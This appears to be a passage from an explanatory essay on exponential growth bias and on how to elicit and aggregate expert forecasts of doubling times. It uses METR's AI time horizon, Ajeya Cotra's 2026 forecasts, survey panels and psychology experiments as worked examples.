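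An expert's rate and level can pass this check and still be wrong, because the check requires only that they imply the same number of doublings, whatever that number is. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) illustrates the general problem with forecasts for two stores that must add up to a fixed total. Six methods produced six different pairs of forecasts, all of which added up to that total.

### When the expert will not revise

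Some experts will see both results and still keep both answers. One remedy is then to adjust each answer as little as possible to make them agree. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) calls the equivalent adjustment of probabilities "coherentization". For the expert in the example, it would mean taking the midpoint between 6 and 2.64 doublings, which is 4.32 doublings, or 320 hours.

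For probabilities, this adjustment has a good record. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports that removing people's own contradictions made their forecasts more accurate, as a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti predicts. The reasoning carries over to doublings. If the true number is x, the combined squared error of the two original answers is

(6 − x)² + (2.64 − x)² = 2 · (4.32 − x)² + 5.6

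After the adjustment, both answers are 4.32 and only the first term on the right remains, so the combined error falls by 5.6 whatever x turns out to be.

But organisers need one forecast that is good on its own. If the time horizon does double six times, the expert's doubling time was exactly right, and the adjusted forecast of 320 hours is less than a third of the true value. Exponential growth bias makes levels too low, so the midpoint keeps half of the error the check was meant to find. The midpoint would be reasonable if each answer were equally likely to be too high or too low.

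Unequal weights don't solve the problem, because someone has to choose them. Weighting the doubling time three times as heavily as the level would give about 570 hours. In the two-store example in *Coherence is not enough*, changing the weights moved one store's share from 32.5 to 28, though the total stayed the same.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged parts of a problem about an opponent's behaviour, and researchers combined those judgments into forecasts using several rules. Three rules gave better forecasts than asking people directly. A fourth, which produced very extreme forecasts, gave worse ones even though it also enforced consistency. A calculated forecast is only as good as the rule used to calculate it, and this applies equally to the rule that growth stays constant at the rate an expert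 states.

When an expert's doubling time and forecast disagree, the expert's reasons are a better guide to which one to trust than any formula. If the expert names an obstacle, such as a shortage of chips in the second year, the stated doubling time was probably not an average for the whole period. The organisers can ask for separate doubling times before and after the obstacle appears, and a forecast near 100 hours may turn out to be right. If the expert only says that 1,024 hours sounds like too much, the doubling time deserves more trust. People in the experiments often failed to extend a rate correctly even when they knew it, and an expert who hasn't calculated the level has probably made the same mistake.

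Research on probabilities also gives some support for relying on relative answers. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites earlier work in which it helped to ask how much more likely one event is than another and calculate the probabilities from the answers. Estimating a growth factor is a similar judgment, though it compares the same quantity at two dates.

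The doubling time is harder to defend over longer periods. A time horizon of 1,024 hours is about six months of full-time work, and people do carry out projects that long. If the same doubling time lasted ten years, the time horizon would reach more than eight million years of work. An expert would be right to reject that figure, much as Rennert and colleagues were right to reject incomes of $10 billion.

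For a two-year forecast without a stated obstacle, organisers can use 1,024 hours as the main figure and report 100 hours beside it. They should then check whether the choice of figure affects the decision. If a regulator would act once the time horizon passes 80 hours, it would act within two years under either forecast, and only the timing is in dispute. If the threshold is 500 hours, it would act within two years only under the higher forecast, and organisers should say so instead of averaging the two figures.

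## Uncertain rates and answers from several experts

After checking each expert's rate against their level, organisers usually have to combine the panel's answers into one forecast. When growth is exponential, the forecast depends heavily on which numbers they average.

Suppose three experts forecast how the time horizon will grow over the next 24 months and give doubling times of 3, 6 and 12 months. They expect 8, 4 and 2 doublings, or growth by factors of 256, 16 and 4.

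| Summary | Calculation | Growth in two years | From 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average doubling time | (3 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 7 months, or 3.4 doublings | 11-fold | about 215 hours |
| Median | 6 months, or 4 doublings | 16-fold | 320 hours |
| Average doublings per year | (4 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2.33, or 4.67 in two years | 25-fold | about 510 hours |
| Average level | (256 + 16 + 4) / 3 | 92-fold | 1,840 hours |

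The slowest expert has the most influence on the average doubling time, contributing 12 of the total of 21 months, while the fastest has the most influence on the average level, contributing 256 of the total of 276.

The result of averaging growth factors also depends on the unit of time. The experts' yearly factors of 16, 4 and 2 average 7.3, which compounds to 54-fold growth in two years. If the organisers average the monthly factors instead, they get 27-fold growth over the same two years. They can avoid this discrepancy by converting the growth factors into doublings before averaging.

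### Choosing an average

Averaging the experts' doubling times gives their average wait for a given time horizon. A time horizon of 160 hours is three doublings away, and the experts expect to wait 9, 18 and 36 months for it. Their average wait is 21 months, which is three times the average doubling time of 7 months. This average is useful to an agency that wants to know how long it has to prepare, but it gives a poor forecast of the time horizon on a given date.

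Averaging the number of doublings is the same as averaging the three forecasts' positions on a logarithmic graph. This method suits a panel whose members are as likely to overestimate by a given factor as to underestimate by it.

The average level is the expected value if each expert is equally likely to be right. Organisers need it when costs are proportional to the quantity being forecast. If the three forecasts were about electricity use and the price per unit stayed the same, the expected bill would be 92 times today's. It is harder to think of a cost or benefit proportional to the time horizon.

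The median is the safest choice for a headline figure. It is the same whether the organisers work with doubling times, growth rates or levels, because converting the answers doesn't change which expert is in the middle. It is also less sensitive to extreme answers. If the fastest expert said 2 months instead of 3, the median would still be 16, but the average level would jump from 92 to 1,372. The organisers should report the lowest and highest answers beside the median, since it doesn't show how far apart the experts are.

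Organisers can also convert a published median forecast into a doubling time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April. That is 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7 months. The median expert also expected 8 hours by 2030, which implies a doubling time of well over two years after 2026. If all the experts were consistent, the median levels and the median date would lie on one curve. So either the panel expected a sharp slowdown or some of its members contradicted themselves.

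### Converting one expert's range

A single expert may also be unsure of the doubling time. Organisers can ask for percentiles, such as the doubling time that the expert thinks has a 10% chance of being too long. This table converts one expert's answers for the next two years, starting from 20 hours:

| Percentile of the doubling time | Doubling time | Doublings | Level | Percentile of the level |
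|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 3 months | 8 | 5,120 hours | 90th |
| 50th | 4 months | 6 | 1,280 hours | 50th |
| 90th | 6 months | 4 | 320 hours | 10th |

The order reverses because a shorter doubling time means more growth. If d_p is the doubling time at percentile p, the level at percentile 100 − p after a time T is

L_(100−p) = L0 · 2^(T/d_p)

Growth rates need no reversal, since a higher rate means a higher level.

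The Manifold prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) lists approximate doubling times beside its time horizons. A horizon of 6 hours corresponds to a doubling time of 9 months, and 8 hours to 7 months. At one point traders put the chance of a horizon below 8 hours at 12%, which is the same as a 12% chance of a doubling time longer than 7 months.

In the table, the expert's range is symmetric in doublings, with two on either side of the median. But it is strongly skewed in hours, since the low end is 960 hours below the median and the high end is 3,840 hours above it.

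The skew pulls the mean level above the median. If the number of doublings follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

mean level = median level · e^((s · ln 2)² / 2)

Here s is 1.56, so the mean is 1.8 times the median, or about 2,300 hours. The expert would put the chance of reaching that level at only 29%. Organisers who calculate a level from the mean number of doublings get the median level, 1,280 hours, and should not call it the expected value.

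The gap between the mean and the median widens with time. If the expert is unsure of the rate but expects it to stay constant, the mean after four years is about ten times the median. If growth instead varies independently from one two-year period to the next, some of the variation cancels out and the mean is only 3.2 times the median. The same problem arises in investing, where Farago and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed*, conclude that the mean is a poor guide to typical returns over long periods.

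### Experts who allow for no growth

An expert who expects no growth would give an infinite doubling time. Adding this expert to the first three makes the average doubling time infinite, however fast the others expect growth to be. If the experts instead give the number of doublings, this expert's answer is 0, and the average falls from 4.67 to 3.5, which means 11-fold growth.

The median still exists, but with four experts it lies between two doubling times, 6 and 12 months. Averaging those gives 9 months, or 6.3-fold growth over two years. Averaging the two growth levels instead gives 10-fold growth, and averaging the numbers of doublings gives 8-fold. Organisers should choose one method in advance, and averaging doublings is a sensible choice because it gives equal weight to equal growth factors.

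Surveys that ask for dates have the same difficulty with "never". In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey, experts gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human jobs. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". The median was 2040 and the mean 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, so a few very late dates moved the mean by decades. A mean also has to leave out "never" answers, which a median can count as later than any year.

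If an expert gives no growth a 20% chance, the 90th percentile of their doubling time is infinite, and the 10th percentile of their forecast level is today's 20 hours. The organisers should check that the expert really means no growth, because someone who says "It will not double" may still expect a rise from 20 hours to 30 over two years, which is a doubling time of 41 months.

### How people judge uncertain growth

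Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, tested whether people can work out such skewed ranges themselves. In one experiment, an asset worth 10,000 rose by 70% or fell by 60% in each of twelve periods, with equal probability. The average change is +5% a period, so the mean final value is about 18,000. But the median is only 989, because a rise and a fall together multiply the value by 1.7 · 0.4 = 0.68, and the median outcome has six of each.

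The researchers asked 69 Berlin students to bet on one of five ranges for the final value, with a prize of €20. The lowest range, up to 6,400, had an 80% chance of winning, yet only 6% of the students chose it. The most popular range, chosen by 43%, was 12,800 to 19,200, which contains the mean.

In the main experiment, 127 students each judged two of four assets that started at 100, and named the most likely value after twelve periods. For these assets, that value is also the median. The third column shows the answer of someone who adds up the percentage changes without compounding:

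| Possible changes per period | Correct answer | Without compounding | Students' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.89 | 160 | 87% too high |
| +40% or −30% | 88.58 | 160 | 70% too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 178.97 | 160 | 57% too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% too low |

For the first asset, half of the students gave an answer more than twelve times too high. Neglecting compounding can therefore make a median forecast too high when large losses keep undoing the gains, or too low when growth is fast and never reverses. The record time horizon resembles the last asset because it can rise quickly or slowly but cannot fall.

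Ensthaler and colleagues also asked 58 London students for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the value of an asset that rose or fell by about 20% each period. Over 140 periods, the true 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.2 and 746. In each of five rounds, between 89% and 100% of the students who judged this asset gave too narrow a range, although they had calculators. The errors were much smaller over 14 periods, where the skew is mild.

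Practice helped little. When another group of students judged the first asset five times and saw a sample outcome after each round, the share who put the median too high fell only from 98% to 86%. A further group received a page that worked out the first two periods and listed the chances of winning for every option. About 70% of them found the correct range in the first round, compared with nobody in the group without the page. The page nearly gave them the answer, so this result shows that people will use a correct calculation if they get one, but not that the students had learned to compound.

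AI experts have no known odds to work from, but to give a range for a future level, they have to do the same kind of compounding for several growth rates at once.

### Asking for ranges as rates

Organisers should therefore ask for the range of the doubling time, convert it by computer and show the expert the resulting levels. For the expert in the percentile table, they could write, "Your answers imply a 10% chance that the time horizon will be below 320 hours in two years, and a 10% chance that it will be above 5,120." If the expert has good reasons to rule out 5,120 hours, they should revise the short end of their doubling time range.

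A wide range of forecast levels can imply a very narrow range of doubling times. For example, "1,280 hours, give or take 480" runs from 800 to 1,760 hours, which corresponds to doubling times between 4.5 and 3.7 months. The range in hours sounds cautious, but few experts would claim to know the doubling time that precisely.

Organisers should ask for the median as well as the two ends. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw skewed samples judged the median fairly well but put the mean too close to it. This doesn't contradict the Berlin results, because those students saw no sample and had to work out the distribution. An expert who has seen many past growth rates may well have a good sense of the median rate.

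### Combining several ranges

Organisers who collect a range from each expert can combine either the percentiles or the probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) does both. It asked experts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. The researchers also fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and pooled the distributions with equal weight. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, wider than the 9% to 28% given by the medians. Disagreement between experts accounted for 47% of the variation in the pooled distribution, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

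Averaging percentiles hides much of that disagreement. If the first three experts were each certain of their doubling times, averaging their percentiles would forecast 25-fold growth if done in doublings, or 92-fold if done in levels, both with no uncertainty. Pooling gives growth by factors of 4, 16 and 256 a one-third chance each, whichever unit the organisers use.

Neither method is always more accurate. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging percentiles always gives the narrower forecast. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that pooling makes the forecast too wide if the experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, while averaging percentiles can leave it too narrow if they are overconfident. It recommends testing both methods on past data, but organisers have few past forecasts of AI. Pooling seems the safer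 default, because the London students' ranges were far too narrow over long periods.

Pooling also gives a direct answer when a decision depends on a threshold. If three experts put the chance of passing 500 hours within two years at 90%, 40% and 5%, the pooled chance is 45%, whether they thought in hours or in doubling times.

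## Whether past AI forecasts show the bias

People who build AI systems often complain that everyone else fails to grasp exponential progress. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made this complaint in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He compared the debate about AI with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists treated the coming wave as a remote possibility although the trend in case numbers already pointed to it. He argued that people see AI systems make mistakes today and conclude that the systems will never do the work well.

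Schrittwieser also forecast that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, which he considered fairly conservative. If that means a time horizon of 8 hours, it required a doubling about every six months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's estimate for a model released in February 2026 was already about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that even someone warning others about the error guessed too low. He did account for compounding, so he probably assumed too slow a growth rate.

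### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign of exponential growth bias is a level that is too low for the growth rate the same expert states. A level that merely turns out too low can have other causes. Suppose the time horizon is 5 hours, five experts all forecast 14 hours in a year's time, and it actually reaches 40. Each of them could have gone wrong for a different reason:

| Cause of the low forecast | Past doubling time, according to the expert | Expected doubling time | Doublings ratio |
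|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | 4 months (correct) | 4 months | 0.5 |
| An outdated rate | 8 months (it was 4) | 8 months | 1 |
| A trend that sped up after the forecast | 8 months (correct) | 8 months | 1 |
| An expected slowdown | 4 months (correct) | 8 months | 1 |
| A test without enough long tasks | 4 months (correct) | 4 months | 0.5 |

An expert who expects METR's test to run out of long tasks has the same ratio as a biased expert. To tell them apart, organisers can ask what the expert would forecast if METR had enough long tasks.

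The bias can also look like an outdated rate, because an expert who remembers past growth as a series of additions will state too long a doubling time. A rough way to tell the two apart is to check whether the stated doubling time matches a published figure, such as METR's original 7 months. An outdated one usually does, while a misremembered one could be anything.

Published forecasts rarely include both a rate and a level. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are useful because she explained how she arrived at them.

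### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the longest reported time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and Cotra calculated that at this rate the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

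The compounding is right, since two doublings of 4 hours 49 minutes give 19 hours. Her range also suggests that she was thinking in ratios, because it extends 9 hours below the median and 16 above, but about 0.7 doublings in each direction. A linear forecast would have been much lower. The time horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, and the same gain per month would have led to about 12 hours at the end of 2026.

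The assumed rate explains the low median. This table starts from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 and applies different doubling times:

| Doubling time | Origin | Level at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's first estimate, models since 2019 | 18 hours |
| 5.7 months | implied by Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| 4.3 months | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 61 hours |
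| 2.9 months | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 110 hours |

METR (2026) published the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates two weeks after Cotra's forecast, but the estimates cover models that had already been released. Most of the acceleration had therefore happened before January, and Cotra's rate was a compromise between the old trend and a new one that she could not yet see clearly.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, so the increase over Opus 4.5 could be anything from a seventh of a doubling to almost four doublings. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally and gave other reasons for changing her mind. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.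 AI agents had also written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months.

In March she guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Part of this revision comes from the higher starting point. At her old rate, the time horizon would have grown from 12 hours to about 45. Reaching 100 hours requires a faster rate, with a doubling every three and a half months. Measured in doublings, the faster rate accounts for slightly more than half of the revision.

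Cotra also saw a reason why growth might become faster than exponential. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes many months can often be split into pieces of a few weeks. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on projects of almost any length, with some agents managing the others. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

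By late November, the January median looked too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it equals Cotra's 80th percentile from January but is less than half of the 100 hours or more she forecast in March. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, growing from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months, and the year has less than four weeks left. Unless METR measures a much longer time horizon for a newer model, the January forecast will turn out closer than the March one, because January's was 0.7 doublings too low and March's was at least 1.3 too high.

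Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was more accurate than her time horizon forecast. The top score was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Newer models have since scored higher. The index forecast was better because the rate she assumed was closer to what happened. Progress on the index is roughly linear, so extending it requires no compounding, but that doesn't explain the difference, because she compounded correctly for the time horizon too.

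### A stated rate and level that disagree

One of Cotra's January forecasts gives a growth rate and a level that are inconsistent. The forecast is for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calculated as their December revenue multiplied by 12. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she put the figure for December 2025 at $30.5 billion and gave a median of $110 billion for December 2026. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6-fold. A fivefold increase would bring revenue to about $152 billion. The doublings ratio between her median forecast and a fivefold increase is 0.8.

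The $110 billion level is too low for the stated rate, since five times $30.5 billion is $152.5 billion. The bias is an unlikely explanation, because going from one December to the next takes a single multiplication, with no compounding. She may have changed one of the numbers and forgotten to change the other, or started from a 2025 figure of $22 billion, which gives $110 billion when multiplied by five.

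Cotra's previous revenue forecast went wrong in a different way. In December 2024, she answered a yearly forecasting survey run by Sage, which gave the AI companies' revenue as about $4.5 billion. She multiplied this by the growth factor she thought right and got about $17 billion for December 2025, a little over half of the actual $30.5 billion.

A friend of hers later found that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. With her growth factor of 3.8, that would have given $24 billion. Measured in doublings, the wrong starting figure therefore accounts for 60% of the error, and a growth factor that was too small accounts for the rest.

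### Forecasts that were too high

Cotra's forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly too high. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on it jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. She notes that people are usually thought to underestimate benchmark results and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice, and that her record was the reverse.

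Others also expected too much of 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of that. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed that doubling times would keep getting shorter. Commenters in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), pointed out that the scenario's trend required a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best models were at 75%. One of the scenario's curves also had the time horizon at 80% success reaching 4 hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, so the time horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months.

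Later forecasts missed in the other direction, underestimating progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a researcher who was surprised by how capable Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were, and then surprised again by Opus 4.6, even though expectations had risen. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues, the *AI 2027* forecasters, moved their estimates for an "automated coder" about a year and a half earlier, one of them from late 2029 to mid-2028. They attribute this partly to METR's new task suite, newly tested models and their own revised doubling times. In November, Lifland and colleagues called the speed-up that METR had found at Anthropic "very unexpected".

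Linear thinking is an unlikely explanation for these later surprises. The group had built a model in which growth can be faster than exponential, and its main error in 2025 was to expect too much progress. Within about a year it had erred in both directions, though its members understood compound growth the whole time. A change in the pace of progress fits this record much better.

The same forecast for 2026 can be too low for METR's tasks and far too high for everyday work. Naam calculates that the time horizon at 80% success in the original *AI 2027* scenario was 111 times as long as the one OpenAI's agents achieve on the company's own research tasks, and 114 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

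### Groups of forecasters

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) answered questions about the coming decades. In 2025 the institute reviewed the answers that it could already check. These are the average probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

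| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2025 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI. But they overestimated some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen, so they were not cautious about all technology.

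None of the four questions in the table required exponential thinking, though the table is often taken as evidence that people can't do it. Three questions concern scores that can't exceed 100%, so a score above 50% can't double. The fourth is about a single event. Participants may have underestimated the growth in computing power behind these results, but their answers can't show whether they did.

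The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked about a quantity that can keep doubling, the time horizon at 80% success. In spring 2026, its median expert expected this horizon to double every 7 months for the rest of the year, the rate METR had published a year earlier, reaching 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but only 8 hours by 2030. The 80% horizon has been between a tenth and a fifth as long as the horizon at 50% success, so if the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, the 80% horizon is probably between 4 and 8 hours. In that case, the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 is already too low, and its forecast for 2030 may be too low as well.

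An outdated rate is enough to explain the forecast for 2026, but the forecast for 2030 is harder to explain. The time horizon rose from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, which is a gain of 2.7 hours a year. Adding that much every year would have brought it to 11 hours by the start of 2030 and 14 by the end. The panel's median is lower than both, so neglected compounding alone can't explain it. Many of the experts probably expected a marked slowdown, unless they treated 2030 as a separate question and chose a number that sounded large.

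People close to the measurements also guessed too low, though by less. In late 2025, when the record time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR employees forecast its length at the end of 2026 in a rough poll. On average, they gave it a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and a 29% chance of passing 32. This puts their median slightly above 20 hours, or almost three doublings in about a year, which is much faster growth than the long-run trend.

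Surveys that ask for the date of an event are even harder to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. Between them, the median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. But respondents didn't state a growth rate or the level of ability they thought each milestone required. Wording the same milestone differently can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, which is about as much as the 13-year change between the surveys.

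None of the group questions described here asked the same person for both a growth rate and a level, so nobody can calculate a doublings ratio for any participant. Sage asked for benchmark scores and revenue, the tournament for scores and dates, and the panel for levels at successive dates. The organisers wanted forecasts and had no particular reason to test for this bias.

### Whether low forecasts are reasonable

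An expert may also have good reason to forecast less growth than the trend implies. When people continue a rising series of numbers, they tend to guess too low, and when they continue a falling one, too high. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers studied this habit in *Trend damping* (2013). They found that people instead exaggerated the trend when a series was already flattening or had only a gentle slope. This counts against one explanation of the habit, that people start from the last value and adjust it too little, because too small an adjustment can't exaggerate a trend.

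The other series that participants saw also influenced their forecasts, but people who saw only one series still damped its trend. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have partly adapted to a world in which trends usually flatten. If so, damping may help people forecast real trends, even though it looks like an error in the laboratory.

Statisticians damp trends on purpose. In a method that Gardner and McKenzie proposed in 1985, the growth in each period is the growth in the previous one multiplied by a factor φ slightly below 1. If a quantity has been doubling once per period, the number of doublings expected over the next n periods is

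φ + φ² + … + φⁿ = φ · (1 − φⁿ) / (1 − φ)

With φ = 0.9 and periods of 4 months, this gives 4.2 doublings instead of six in two years, so a time horizon of 20 hours would reach about 370 hours instead of 1,280. It would never exceed about 10,000 hours, which is nine doublings.

An unbiased expert who reasons this way would still have a doublings ratio of 0.7 if they stated today's doubling time instead of the two-year average.

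Damping would have made forecasts more accurate in 2018, when OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months just before the pace fell. But damping can't be the whole explanation for low forecasts of exponential growth. In the experiment by Ciccione and colleagues, people continued straight lines with almost no bias and guessed too low only on exponential curves. If they were damping every trend, they should have flattened the straight lines too.

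In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' earlier forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with what two simple kinds of model would have predicted from the data available at the time. One kind assumed that costs fall at a steady rate over time, and the other that they fall as the total amount installed grows. Overall, the models were more accurate than the experts. Their medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often.

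But the models also underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. A fitted formula makes no compounding errors, so its misses must have another cause. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces probably changed the whole sector. Fitted trends can also underestimate progress in AI. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* showed that GPT-6 Astra far exceeded the forecast for time horizons without written reasoning. When a fitted trend misses by that much, a similar miss by an expert is weak evidence that the expert misjudged compounding.

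The energy experts' extra error isn't clear evidence of linear thinking either, because costs were falling. If a cost drops from $100 to $80 in a year, someone who expects it to keep losing $20 a year will forecast zero four years later. With a steady 20% annual decline, it would still be $33. Treating a decline as linear therefore makes progress look too fast, but the experts forecast too little progress. People in laboratory studies also predicted too small a fall for such series, so both errors may be better described as a general reluctance to move far from the present value.

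The comparison doesn't establish how much to damp forecasts of AI progress. At the start of 2026, experts had specific reasons to expect slower growth, such as Epoch AI's argument that developers would soon be unable to keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly. An expert who lowered a forecast for that reason made a sensible judgement that has so far been wrong. People also disagree about which kinds of work the fast trend applies to. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

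### How large a miss the bias would cause

The size of a forecast's error could in principle help identify its cause, but most forecasts that can be checked so far cover too short a period for this. A quantity that doubles three times grows 8-fold. Someone who instead adds the first gain three times expects 4-fold growth, which is too low by one doubling. Cotra's median was too low by 0.7 doublings, although she compounded correctly. Over one year, an outdated growth rate therefore caused about as large an error as completely linear thinking would have.

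Measurement error is of the same order of magnitude. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times could cause a shift equivalent to 1.2 doublings, so a one-year forecast could miss by that much even if the expert had the right growth rate and made no mistakes.

The difference would be easy to see over ten doublings. The quantity grows 1,024-fold, while a person who keeps adding the first gain expects it to grow 11-fold, 6.5 doublings too few. At recent rates, ten doublings of the time horizon take about three years. Hardly any forecasts of it are that old, because METR only introduced the measure in March 2025. Sarma and colleagues complain more broadly that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its forecasters are.

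Forecasters who publish their numbers and reasoning are also a poor sample for finding the bias. Cotra, Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* forecasters routinely work with doubling times, and their records show that people who compound correctly can still make large errors. An expert who fills in a survey in a few minutes may make different mistakes. Schrittwieser's complaint about politicians and journalists could be right even if it applies to none of the forecasters who publish their reasoning.

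The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could test this by adding one question, about the average doubling time up to 2030, because it already asks the same people for the time horizon at more than one date. Its organisers could then calculate each expert's doublings ratio without waiting until 2030 to learn whose forecast was right.
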